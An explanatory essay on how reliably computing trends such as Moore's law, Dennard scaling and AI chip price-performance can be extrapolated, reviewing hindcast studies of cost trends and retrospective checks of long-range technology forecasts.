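# How far ahead computing trends can be trusted, and whether scaling roadmaps will phase out

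## Which computing trends do forecasters extend, and what drives them?

Computing trends are long-term improvements in chips and computers, such as more transistors per chip, cheaper transistors, and more calculation per dollar. The best known is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Several of these trends have been exponential for decades, and forecasters extend them to estimate how much computing power will exist five, ten or thirty years from now. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on these trends because developers have improved AI systems largely by using more computing power. How far ahead a trend can be reliably extended depends first of all on which trend it is.

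A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If chips start with 1,000 transistors and the count doubles every two years, they have 32,000 after 10 years and about a million after 20. On an ordinary graph, the first decade looks almost flat beside the second. Forecasters therefore use a log scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1,000, then 10,000, then 100,000). Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

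A small error in the slope of a trend line compounds over time. If the true doubling time in the example is two and a half years, the chip has 256,000 transistors after 20 years, a quarter of the forecast. The doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by ln *g*, where *g* is the yearly growth factor. Growth of 49% a year (*g* = 1.49) means doubling about every 1.7 years.

### Moore's two forecasts

A transistor is a very small electrical switch. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire a few transistors together to make a circuit that computes something simple, such as whether two inputs are both 1. A processor contains enormous numbers of these circuits. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds the transistors and their wiring on one piece of silicon.

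Gordon Moore was directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a chip maker, when he published his first forecast in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). He argued that putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package, until defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. The number of components per chip that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. Moore observed that this number had roughly doubled every year, saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years, and forecast 65,000 components per chip by 1975. He also expected the manufacturing cost of a component to fall to a tenth of its 1965 level by 1970. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short account of the forecast, Moore had drawn his trend line through only five data points.

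Ten years later Moore, by then at Intel, reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975) that complexity had kept doubling about every year. From 1959 to 1975 the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, or 640 together. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "cleverness" in devices and circuits, meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface on insulation and wiring. He thought chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but he expected only another factor of four from cleverness, because the best memory designs already packed components about as tightly as was practical. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Extending the overall trend, without examining how long each contributor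 could last, would not have predicted this slowdown.

The name "Moore's law" has since come to cover several different claims. The often-quoted figure of 18 months comes from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was describing chip speed. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling of transistors every two years "with minimal rise in cost". In popular use, the phrase often means only that computers get faster. For about thirty years these differences hardly mattered, because density, speed and cost improved together.

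### Dennard scaling and its end

The physics behind that package is called Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (1974), Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ, lower the voltage by the same factor, and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. The circuit switches κ times faster, and each transistor takes up 1/κ² of the area and uses 1/κ² of the power, so the power used and heat given off per square millimeter stay the same. They built devices at full size and at a fifth of the size, and the measured behavior of the small ones matched the prediction closely.

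For a typical generation of chips κ is about 1.4, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). Since 1.4² is about 2, each generation put twice as many transistors on a chip of roughly the same size and cost. Cost per transistor therefore halved, while the circuits ran 1.4 times faster and the chip ran no hotter. The heat calculation multiplies four terms:

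power per area = circuits per area × capacitance × clock rate × voltage²

= κ² × 1/κ × κ × 1/κ² = 1

Capacitance here measures how much charge a circuit must move to switch, and clock rate is how often it may do so.

The four terms multiply to 1 only if the last one, the voltage, keeps falling, but the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor turns on at its threshold voltage, and even when off it leaks a little current. This leakage grows about tenfold for every tenth of a volt that engineers take off the threshold. The National Research Council explains that thresholds started at around 0.8 volts, where leakage was too small to notice, so designers could lower them for many years with almost no penalty. By the 90-nanometer process node, or manufacturing generation, leakage had begun to affect the power use of whole chips, and designers nearly stopped lowering the voltage. With voltage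 fixed, the four terms multiply to κ² instead of 1, so each new generation would give off twice as much heat per square millimeter if its clock kept speeding up.

Dennard and colleagues pointed to this weakness in 1974, noting that a transistor's behavior below its threshold voltage does not scale because it depends on temperature, not size. It became a practical limit about thirty years later.

Growth in single-processor performance slowed sharply around 2004. Before then, performance had grown about 100-fold per decade, by the National Research Council's estimate, which uses clock rate as its measure. Afterwards it grew about twofold per decade, though the number of transistors per chip kept rising exponentially. By 2010, a 2004 forecast that extended the trend in processor speed would have been about ten times too high, while one that extended the trend in transistor counts would still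 have been on course.

Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work into parts that run at the same time. The calculations behind modern AI are unusually easy to divide this way, and GPUs, which perform many calculations at once, became the main hardware for training AI systems. AI therefore kept benefiting from extra transistors that did little to speed up programs that run one step at a time.

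### Four quantities behind "the computing trend"

Since the package came apart, a forecast has had to name what it is extending. Four quantities commonly pass for "the computing trend".

| Quantity | What it measures | What improves it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimeter of chip | Smaller transistors, tighter layouts |
| Cost per transistor | Dollars to make one transistor | Higher density, cheaper processing of silicon, fewer defects |
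| Price-performance | Operations per second bought by one dollar of hardware | Cheaper and faster transistors, better chip design, lower profit margins |
| AI compute | Computing power available to AI developers or used by them | Better price-performance, more spending |

Moore's law is most closely tied to density, since the number of transistors on a chip is density times the chip's area. Density, cost per transistor, price-performance and AI compute can each change without the others. Density can rise while cost per transistor stays flat, if the cost of a square millimeter of finished silicon rises as fast as density does. Price-performance can rise with the same transistors when designers give more of the chip to the arithmetic that AI needs, or when a seller cuts its price. AI compute can grow even if the other three stay the same, as long as buyers order more chips.

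For AI, price-performance is the most useful hardware measure because it shows how much computing power a budget will buy. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) defines it as calculations per second for each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on a GPU. The latest measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. Price-performance grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval, 36% to 66%), so it doubled about every 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3 years).

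The record covers only three years, and growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest seller. The fitted rate therefore depends largely on one change of generation. A longer comparison, though of only two chips, gives some support: Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, which also works out to nearly 50% a year. A 2022 Epoch AI analysis found slower growth for GPUs, with doubling times of about 2.3 to 3 years depending on the sample. The newer figure weights chips by sales and adjusts for the number format they calculate in, so the gap between the two results does not by itself show that progress has sped up.

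Price-performance also reflects profit margins as well as technology. Nvidia's prices include a high margin, while Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes those chips look like better value than they would be for an outside buyer. A change in margins, or in who makes the chips, would change price-performance even if the technology stayed the same. The performance figures are also peak values from specification sheets, and real programs achieve less.

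### Better chips and bigger budgets

Total computing power grows when a dollar buys more and when buyers spend more dollars. For the chips bought in a year, the relation is exact:

yearly growth factor of AI compute = growth factor of price-performance × growth factor of spending

Spending and price-performance need to be measured in the same inflation-adjusted dollars. Total computing power in operation follows changes in either with a lag, because older chips stay in use and new ones take time to install.

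Epoch AI's quarterly figures show how much higher spending and better chips each contributed to growth in computing power. Spending on the chips in its sample was about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, while spending roughly tripled, so the computing power bought rose about 3.8-fold (1.23 × 3.1). In 2025 performance per dollar improved by 91% and spending rose by 63%, so the computing power bought rose about 3.1-fold (1.91 × 1.63). Growth was similar in the two years, but it came mostly from higher spending in 2024, while better chips contributed more than spending did in 2025.

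The two factors can keep growing for very different lengths of time because they have different limits. The physics of small switches, the rising difficulty of making them, and the supply of better designs limit price-performance. Gains already made tend to last because manufacturers retain the knowledge of how to build better chips. Spending depends on how much investors will finance and how much customers will eventually pay. It has no physical limit, but it can fall within a year if buyers lose confidence. The factors affect each other, for example when chip sales fund research into the next generation, but one can stall while the other continues to grow.

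According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Computation per dollar has therefore grown only about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in compute on a log scale. Spending cannot keep growing at this rate for another decade, whatever happens to chips. Ten more years would multiply the cost of a training run by about 276,000, raising a $100 million run to $28 trillion, which is nearly a year's output of the United States economy.

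Training with more compute has reliably produced more capable AI systems, so many forecasts start from the date when some large amount of compute will become available. That date is very sensitive to the growth rate, so forecasters care how long chip spending and price-performance will each keep growing. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a certain ability needs yearly chip purchases with a thousand times the computing power of today's. If the computing power purchased keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since 2024, reaching that level will take about seven and a half years. If spending levels off and only price-performance keeps improving, at 49% a year, it will take a little over seventeen years.

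## How fast does a trend forecast lose accuracy as it looks further ahead?

A trend line extended ten years ahead gives one number and no margin of error. To add a margin, a forecaster has to know how far technologies have strayed from their trends in the past, and how that error grows with the forecast horizon (the number of years ahead). Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for the expected error and tested it on the cost histories of 53 technologies. They forecast unit cost, such as dollars per transistor or per watt of solar panel, so that they could compare very different products. They used "Moore's law" to mean any steady exponential fall in cost, which is much broader than the observation about transistor counts.

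### Two sources of error

The traditional way to extend a cost trend is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treat each year's distance from the line as temporary noise. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift, in which log cost moves each year by a steady amount plus a random shock that is never undone:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the natural logarithm of cost in year t, and μ is the drift, which is negative when cost is falling. The shock n(t) averages zero and has standard deviation K, the volatility. If μ is −0.10, cost falls by about 10% in a typical year. A shock of +0.2 makes the product 22% more expensive than it would otherwise have been, in that year and every later year. A forecast therefore starts from the latest cost, even if that cost is off the old trend line.

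The forecaster does not know μ and has to estimate it as the average of the last m yearly changes. Call the estimate μ̂. The forecast for τ years ahead is y(t) + μ̂τ, while the true value will be y(t) + μτ plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other leaves

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of τ future shocks

The variances of independent shocks add up, so the second part has variance τK². The average of m changes has variance K²/m, and multiplying the mistake in the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two parts also add:

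variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from events after the forecast. Good and bad years partly cancel, so this error grows only as the square root of the horizon, but even an endless record of past costs would not remove it. The τ²/m term comes from misestimating the slope. That error adds up in the same direction every year, so its effect grows in proportion to the horizon, and only a longer record can shrink it. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record, and beyond that the slope error is larger.

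Forecasts from short records are therefore less accurate. Epoch AI's quarterly series on the price-performance of AI chips spans less than three years of change. By this formula, a ten-year forecast from such a record has an error almost twice as large, on a log scale, as a forecast from 37 years of equally volatile data. In practice the gap would be wider, because the forecaster must also estimate the volatility from the same few observations. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by multiplying the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which adds about 6% to the variance when m is 37 and doubles it when m is 5. With three yearly changes or fewer, the expected squared error has no finite value.

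### What the hindcasts found

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, most of them from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of published cost records assembled by researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals or metals. Only a handful, such as transistors, memory chips and hard disks, are related to computing.

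The test was a hindcast, which makes forecasts from past dates using only the data available then and compares them with what followed. For every technology and starting year, the hindcast estimated drift and volatility from the five most recent yearly changes, then forecast the cost in each later year up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. Five changes are a poor basis for a real forecast, but the short window allowed many more tests. Dividing each error by the estimated volatility put technologies as different as beer and memory chips on the same scale, so all the errors could be analyzed together.

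The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been. The formula treats each year's shock as unrelated to the last, whereas in the data a year of unusually fast progress tends to come before another. One cause is mundane: many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging a randomly moving cost over each year makes neighboring changes resemble each other. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each shock arrive again the following year:

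y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1)

Each shock v now counts 1 + θ times in the long run, and the good and bad years cancel less. For long records and horizons, the variance of the error rises by a factor of (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) relative to independent shocks with the same yearly volatility. With θ = 0.63 the factor is 1.9, about the size of the discrepancy. The full formula is

variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

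The value 0.63 should be treated with some caution. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the cost records, the average was only about 0.25, and simulations with that value matched the real errors too poorly to accept. They then chose 0.63 because it best reproduced the hindcast errors, so the agreement in overall size is not independent confirmation. The stronger evidence is that one value fitted at nearly all of the 20 horizons and that the rescaled errors followed the predicted bell-like distribution. Still, the larger θ may reflect errors that have another cause, such as occasional changes in drift.

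They also lengthened the window from 4 past changes to 16, and the errors shrank about as much as the formula predicts. If drifts changed often, old data would be misleading and a longer window would soon stop helping. This is the paper's best evidence that cost trends are fairly stable over a decade or two.

Farmer and Lafond detected no bias in cost forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Further out, costs tended to end up higher than forecast, which means that progress was somewhat slower than the trend implied. A gradual slowdown would produce this pattern, but the evidence is thin. Judging by the record lengths they list, the one-year test has 684 forecasts covering all 53 technologies, while the twenty-year test has only 121 covering nine technologies, and 54 of those forecasts are for American milk. Giving every technology equal weight did not materially change the overall results, but nine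 technologies are still a small sample.

### A worked example: the cost of a transistor

The dataset of Farmer and Lafond includes 38 years of transistor costs, which gives 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50 a year, so cost fell by about 39% in a typical year and halved every 1.4 years. The volatility is 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead with θ = 0.63, the formula gives

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/37 = 12.70

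variance = 0.24²/1.397 × (−1.26 + 2.623 × 12.70) = 1.32

The standard deviation is the square root of 1.32, or 1.15. Because y is a natural logarithm, an error of 1.15 means the forecast is off by a factor of e^1.15, or about 3.2. The central forecast is a 148-fold fall in cost over the decade, and there is roughly a two-in-three chance that the actual fall is between 47-fold and 470-fold.

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | One-standard-deviation error | Error in years of progress | Error as a share of forecast progress |
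|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.3 | 0.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.1 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 10 | 148-fold | factor of 3.2 | 2.3 | 23% |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 6.1 | 3.6 | 18% |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | factor of 20 | 6.0 | 15% |

These figures depend on θ. Using the estimate from the transistor record alone, 0.19, would reduce the errors to factors of 2.7 at ten years and 4.7 at twenty. The last row also covers a much longer horizon than the main hindcasts.

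Many users of these forecasts want to know how early or late a given cost will arrive. Dividing the logarithmic error by the drift gives the timing error in years. Technologies can rank differently by error in years than by error in cost. For solar panels, with a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, the ten-year error is a factor of only 2.1, but that amounts to more than seven years of progress because solar panels improve slowly. Across the 53 technologies, those that improve faster also tend to be more volatile, though transistors were unusually steady given how quickly they improved.

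A factor of six is modest compared with a 22,000-fold improvement, though it would make the forecast a bad one for someone budgeting a particular purchase. The last column of the table falls toward about 11% as the horizon lengthens, because forecast progress grows in proportion to τ while the effect of future shocks grows only as its square root. At very long horizons, only the percentage uncertainty in the slope remains. The formula has no cutoff year after which the trend stops being usable.

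The same arithmetic makes a stall look nearly impossible. Ten years of forecast progress is more than four times the standard deviation, so the calculated chance that transistors would be no cheaper after a decade is below one in 100,000. I am skeptical of odds this extreme, which follow from the assumption that the drift is constant. For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond put the chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

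A forecaster who thinks the trend has even a 5% chance of breaking within the decade should give that chance far more weight than the formula's tail probabilities.

Suppose the drift itself shifts each year by a small random amount with standard deviation q. Each shift affects every later year, so together they add roughly q²τ³/3 to the variance. The error then grows faster than the trend, and the forecast eventually becomes worthless. Farmer and Lafond saw no sign of such growth within 20 years. But a small q has little effect early on, so their test cannot rule out one that would matter at 30 or 40 years.

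Drifts can also change abruptly, as the growth of single-processor speed did around 2004. If processor speed had been as volatile as transistor cost, with an equally long record, the formula would have given the tenfold shortfall of 2010 a probability well under 1%. There was warning of this in the physics of leaking transistors, but not in the record of past speeds. A known ceiling is another kind of information from outside the record. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) offers a forecasting method, with its own measured accuracy, for technologies whose spread levels off along an S-curve.

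### Forecasting from production instead of time

A forecast based only on the calendar implies that costs would fall at the same rate whether factories made a thousand units or a billion. The main rival is Wright's law, the observation that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

c = B × x^(−w)

Here c is unit cost, x is the total number of units ever made, and B and w are constants for each technology. Each doubling of x multiplies cost by 2^(−w). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimates w at 0.849 for transistors, so their cost fell by about 44% with each doubling.

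*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with five alternatives on 62 technologies, using records of 10 to 39 years. One alternative was a plain exponential in time. Another, from Goddard, relates cost to the current year's production, on the theory that large factories are cheaper to run per unit. The other three were Wright's law with a one-year lag, a mixture of Wright and Goddard, and a mixture of Wright and time.

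Wright's law produced the best hindcasts, followed closely by the exponential in time. Goddard's law did worse at short horizons. Nordhaus's mixture of Wright's law with time fitted past data well, but its errors on new data were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Across all the technologies, the typical error was a factor of roughly 1.5 ten years ahead and 3 twenty years ahead. These errors are smaller than the transistor errors mainly because most of the technologies change slowly. Unlike the random-walk formula, the curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted to the errors has them growing faster than the trend beyond about seven years. They chose that curve because it described their data well, without a theory of where errors come from, so it is weak evidence about long-range forecasts. But the difference between the curve and the formula shows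 that the reassuring last column of the transistor table depends on the choice of model.

Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why Wright's law and a trend over time perform almost equally well. If cumulative production grows exponentially, as x = A × e^(gt), and cost changes as e^(μt), then eliminating t makes cost proportional to x^(μ/g), which is Wright's law with w = −μ/g. The transistor data match this almost exactly. Cumulative production grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.582 a year and w was 0.849, so cost should have fallen at a rate of 0.582 × 0.849 = 0.494 a year. The measured rate was 0.498.

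Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts for 51 technologies using Wright's law, which forecasts from cumulative production, with an error formula like the one for the random walk. The two formulas are identical when production grows at a constant rate. In practice, the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts, because cumulative production tends to rise almost steadily even when yearly output swings widely. Wright's law did slightly better, but the test used actual future production, which a real forecaster would also have to predict.

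Forecasts from Wright's law and calendar forecasts diverge when production growth changes. If the cumulative production of transistors grew half as fast as before, Wright's law would imply that cost halves every 2.8 years instead of every 1.4, a 12-fold improvement over a decade instead of 148-fold. A calendar forecast would not change. Neither set of hindcasts can establish whether more production causes lower costs. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production did not grow exponentially.

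### Computing has sped up before

Over a long enough period, the drift in computing has not been constant. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined six measures of storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They fitted a family of curves that contains ordinary exponential growth as a special case:

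performance = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, this becomes an exponential with a constant doubling time. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks steadily. All six estimates of λ were negative and statistically significant, so growth had been faster than exponential.

Taken literally, the curve reaches infinite performance on a particular date, which is physically impossible. Nagy and colleagues also found the estimated dates far too uncertain to be useful. Two exponentials joined at a single break, the second steeper, fit the data about equally well, so it is unclear whether progress accelerated continuously or shifted once to a faster rate. Unlike the later work on costs, this study fitted curves to past data without testing them with hindcasts, and the failure of Nordhaus's model shows that such a fit is little assurance of accurate forecasts.

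The finding complicates the advice to use the longest record available. A longer record reduces the error in the slope only if the slope has stayed the same. Someone who averaged computing progress over a century would have underestimated its pace at the end. Farmer and Lafond suggest that a constant exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Past acceleration also doesn't guarantee that the next change will be another acceleration, since the trend could presumably slow down.

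### Do the databases favor success?

Most technologies with long published cost records are ones that people kept making and buying. A product that failed after six years rarely leaves a usable series. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that this bias is probably strong in their sample, because their data come from examples in earlier literature on falling costs.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts also have a selection problem. They dropped the 13 non-improving technologies based on each one's complete record, which a forecaster partway through that record could not have seen. A technology that improved quickly and then stalled was therefore more likely to be dropped, along with its inaccurate forecasts. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis on 10,000 random halves of the dataset and got similar error growth each time. This rules out dependence on a few odd technologies, but not bias from the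 selection, because every half came from the same 53 technologies.

Other work partly answers the objection. Nagy and colleagues' 2013 comparison included every technology with at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, even some that Farmer and Lafond later excluded, such as refined cane sugar. Its errors were still moderate. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) covers more technologies because it estimates rates of improvement from patents and so doesn't need cost records. It also argues that apparent S-curves are short segments of long-run exponential trends. However, it defines those trends by record-breaking performance alone, so they can never decline, and a stall appears only as a gap before the next record.

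The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several share authors and draw on the same database. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford. The institute is now building a public data resource on technological change that will cover both energy and AI.

The most relevant comparison for chips would be with technologies that improved rapidly for decades and then either kept improving or stopped, but the existing records are poorly suited to it. Half of the 53 series in Farmer and Lafond's dataset have 15 yearly observations or fewer. Many of the chemical series end around 1970 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they would not reveal whether a plastic's cost stopped falling in 1980.

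## How have long-range technology forecasts fared when checked?

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts show how a formula would have performed on past data, not how well people forecast when they don't know the outcome. Most long-range technology forecasts are statements that some device or ability will exist by a certain year, rather than formulas. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have gone back to collections of such statements and counted how many came true. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, the share that came true ranges from 14% to 76% across studies, largely because the studies defined success differently.

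### Methods other than extrapolation

The simplest alternative to extending a trend is to ask an expert. Experts know about obstacles and projects that no data series records, but they can overrate the work they know personally and assume that its funding will continue. When several experts meet, the most senior or most confident may sway the rest. RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s and 1960s to improve on such panels. Organizers send the experts a series of questionnaires and give them controlled feedback on the group's opinions between rounds (National Academies, *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies*, 2010). The experts' answers usually converge, but if they share a blind spot, they will agree on the wrong answer.

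Prediction markets estimate an event's probability from the price traders pay for contracts that pay out if it happens, rather than from questionnaires. Few people want to tie up money for ten years, so markets are weakest at long horizons. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, also complains that markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people game the rules for how questions are settled.

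Other methods start from past cases. A forecaster may pick a reference class, such as all technologies that improved tenfold in a decade, and count how often they did so again. Forecasting by analogy relies on just one or two similar cases. Both methods depend on which cases the forecaster chooses. Comparing chips to airliners, whose cruising speed has barely changed since the 1960s, gives a more pessimistic forecast than comparing them to optical fiber.

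Forecasters who use growth curves assume that a technology will follow an S-curve, and they estimate its ceiling from the data. But until growth starts to slow, the data contain very little information about the ceiling. Scenarios describe several possible futures so that planners can prepare for each. They seldom include probabilities, so they are nearly impossible to score for accuracy, and a lot of detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is.

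### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. Albright had a panel of eight people with industrial and academic backgrounds judge the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that each judge rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that came true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant one that had not come true yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, which is fairly strict, since a forecast would fail if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3.

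About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best rated included cheap, high-capacity communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. Albright kept vague forecasts on the list and let the judges interpret them. The judges disagreed most about vague items such as new techniques for keeping physically fit. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, rescored the forecasts and got a similar result. He found that 49 of the 100 innovations had clearly occurred by the end of the century and another 25 were close.

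Whether 45% is a bad score depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, but they also denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser reasonably infers their confidence from a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they gave odds of up to five to one in favor, or about 83%. Their confidence in the main list must have been higher, so they were badly overconfident.

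Accuracy varied widely by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% were correct in computers and communication, and about half or fewer were correct in each of the others, which included materials, aerospace, and defense. Albright explains that computing and communication equipment was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. Cheaper equipment also let more people experiment with it, which helped to sustain the trend. In an earlier study by George Wise (1976), the share of correct forecasts ranged from 18% (for housing technology) to 78% across 18 fields, according to the textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*.

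### Larger samples, scored by method and horizon

Kahn and Wiener's list cannot show which forecasting methods work best, since all 100 items came from one project. To find out, the US Department of Defense turned to Carie Mullins and her colleagues at the Tauri Group, an analysis firm that later became part of Bryce Space and Technology. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) summarizes the report that Mullins delivered in 2012. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and set aside 187 that were too vague, incomplete or otherwise unsuitable to assess. The firm's own analysts then judged 1,055 of the rest against documents about what had happened.

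*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports results from the same line of work, and Mullins is a co-author. Of the nine attributes recorded for each forecast, only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a numerical trend, were the most accurate overall, but experts named the most events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, and Fye and colleagues could not explain why from their data.

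*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) gives the success rates by horizon. A forecast succeeded if the event took place within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 that a device would appear in 2010 succeeded if the device appeared between 2007 and 2013. By this rule, about 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more did. Fye and colleagues had already removed forecasts for more than 20 years ahead as outliers, so a few wild guesses about the distant future do not explain the 14% rate.

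That drop is larger than it looks, because the rule allows an error proportional to the forecast's length. In the random-walk model of cost trends, the timing error grows more slowly than the forecast's length, so the success rate under such a rule should be higher for longer forecasts, but it was lower. One likely reason is that a predicted event may never happen, whereas a technology always has some cost in the forecast year.

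Quantitative methods' advantage may arise because people use them on subjects with numerical trends to extend, which may be easier to forecast by any method. Mullins's 2012 report found that six of the eight methods beat a theoretical random guess, but that the recorded attributes were not enough to predict which forecasts would be accurate.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti, both at the US Army Research Laboratory, found that forecasts over even longer horizons fared much better. They collected forecasts for around 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They discarded statements too vague to assess, such as "growing role of information", and reworded the remaining 81 for clarity. The rewording dropped qualifications, so a claim that a weapon might exist if research went well became a claim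 that it would exist.

Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, and between four and ten of them assessed each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested and qualified a working system, put one into use even experimentally, or offered one for sale. Judges could give partial credit, but 71 of the 81 final scores were 0 or 1. When judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than the average, and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the subject best.

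The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about gathering, processing or disrupting information averaged 0.87, and the 43 about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65, a statistically significant difference.

The 14% and 76% success rates cannot be compared directly because the two studies scored forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues tested whether an event happened near a particular year. Kott and Perconti tested whether a military technology existed anywhere by a deadline, so one that arrived 15 years early counted in full. Some of the forecasts they scored also look like small steps from what existed in the 1990s, such as a drone carrying a laser to mark targets. They also could not count important technologies that the forecasters failed to mention, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation. The 76% may help a planner decide what to fund, but predicting when a given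 amount of computing power will be available is closer to what Fye and colleagues tested.

Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate than other forecasts. This is encouraging for anyone who extends computing trends, but the studies cover overlapping decades in which the number of transistors per chip kept doubling. They show that forecasters did well while a strong trend lasted, but offer no evidence that the same people would have foreseen its end. Dan Luu's review of futurists' records also found that people who applied a few big ideas to every question, such as the importance of Moore's law, generally did poorly even when the idea was right.

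### Why old forecasts make poor tests

Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker whose grants often depend on what will happen decades later. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concludes that past forecasting exercises provide little information about how accurate forecasts are ten or more years ahead.

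Some long-range forecasts are hard to check because their wording is vague. A 1964 forecast expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast is. Another from that year predicted a central data storage facility with "wide access", which could mean thousands of users or billions. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check if the data is missing. In 1980 someone predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000, but the available sources had no figures for that year.

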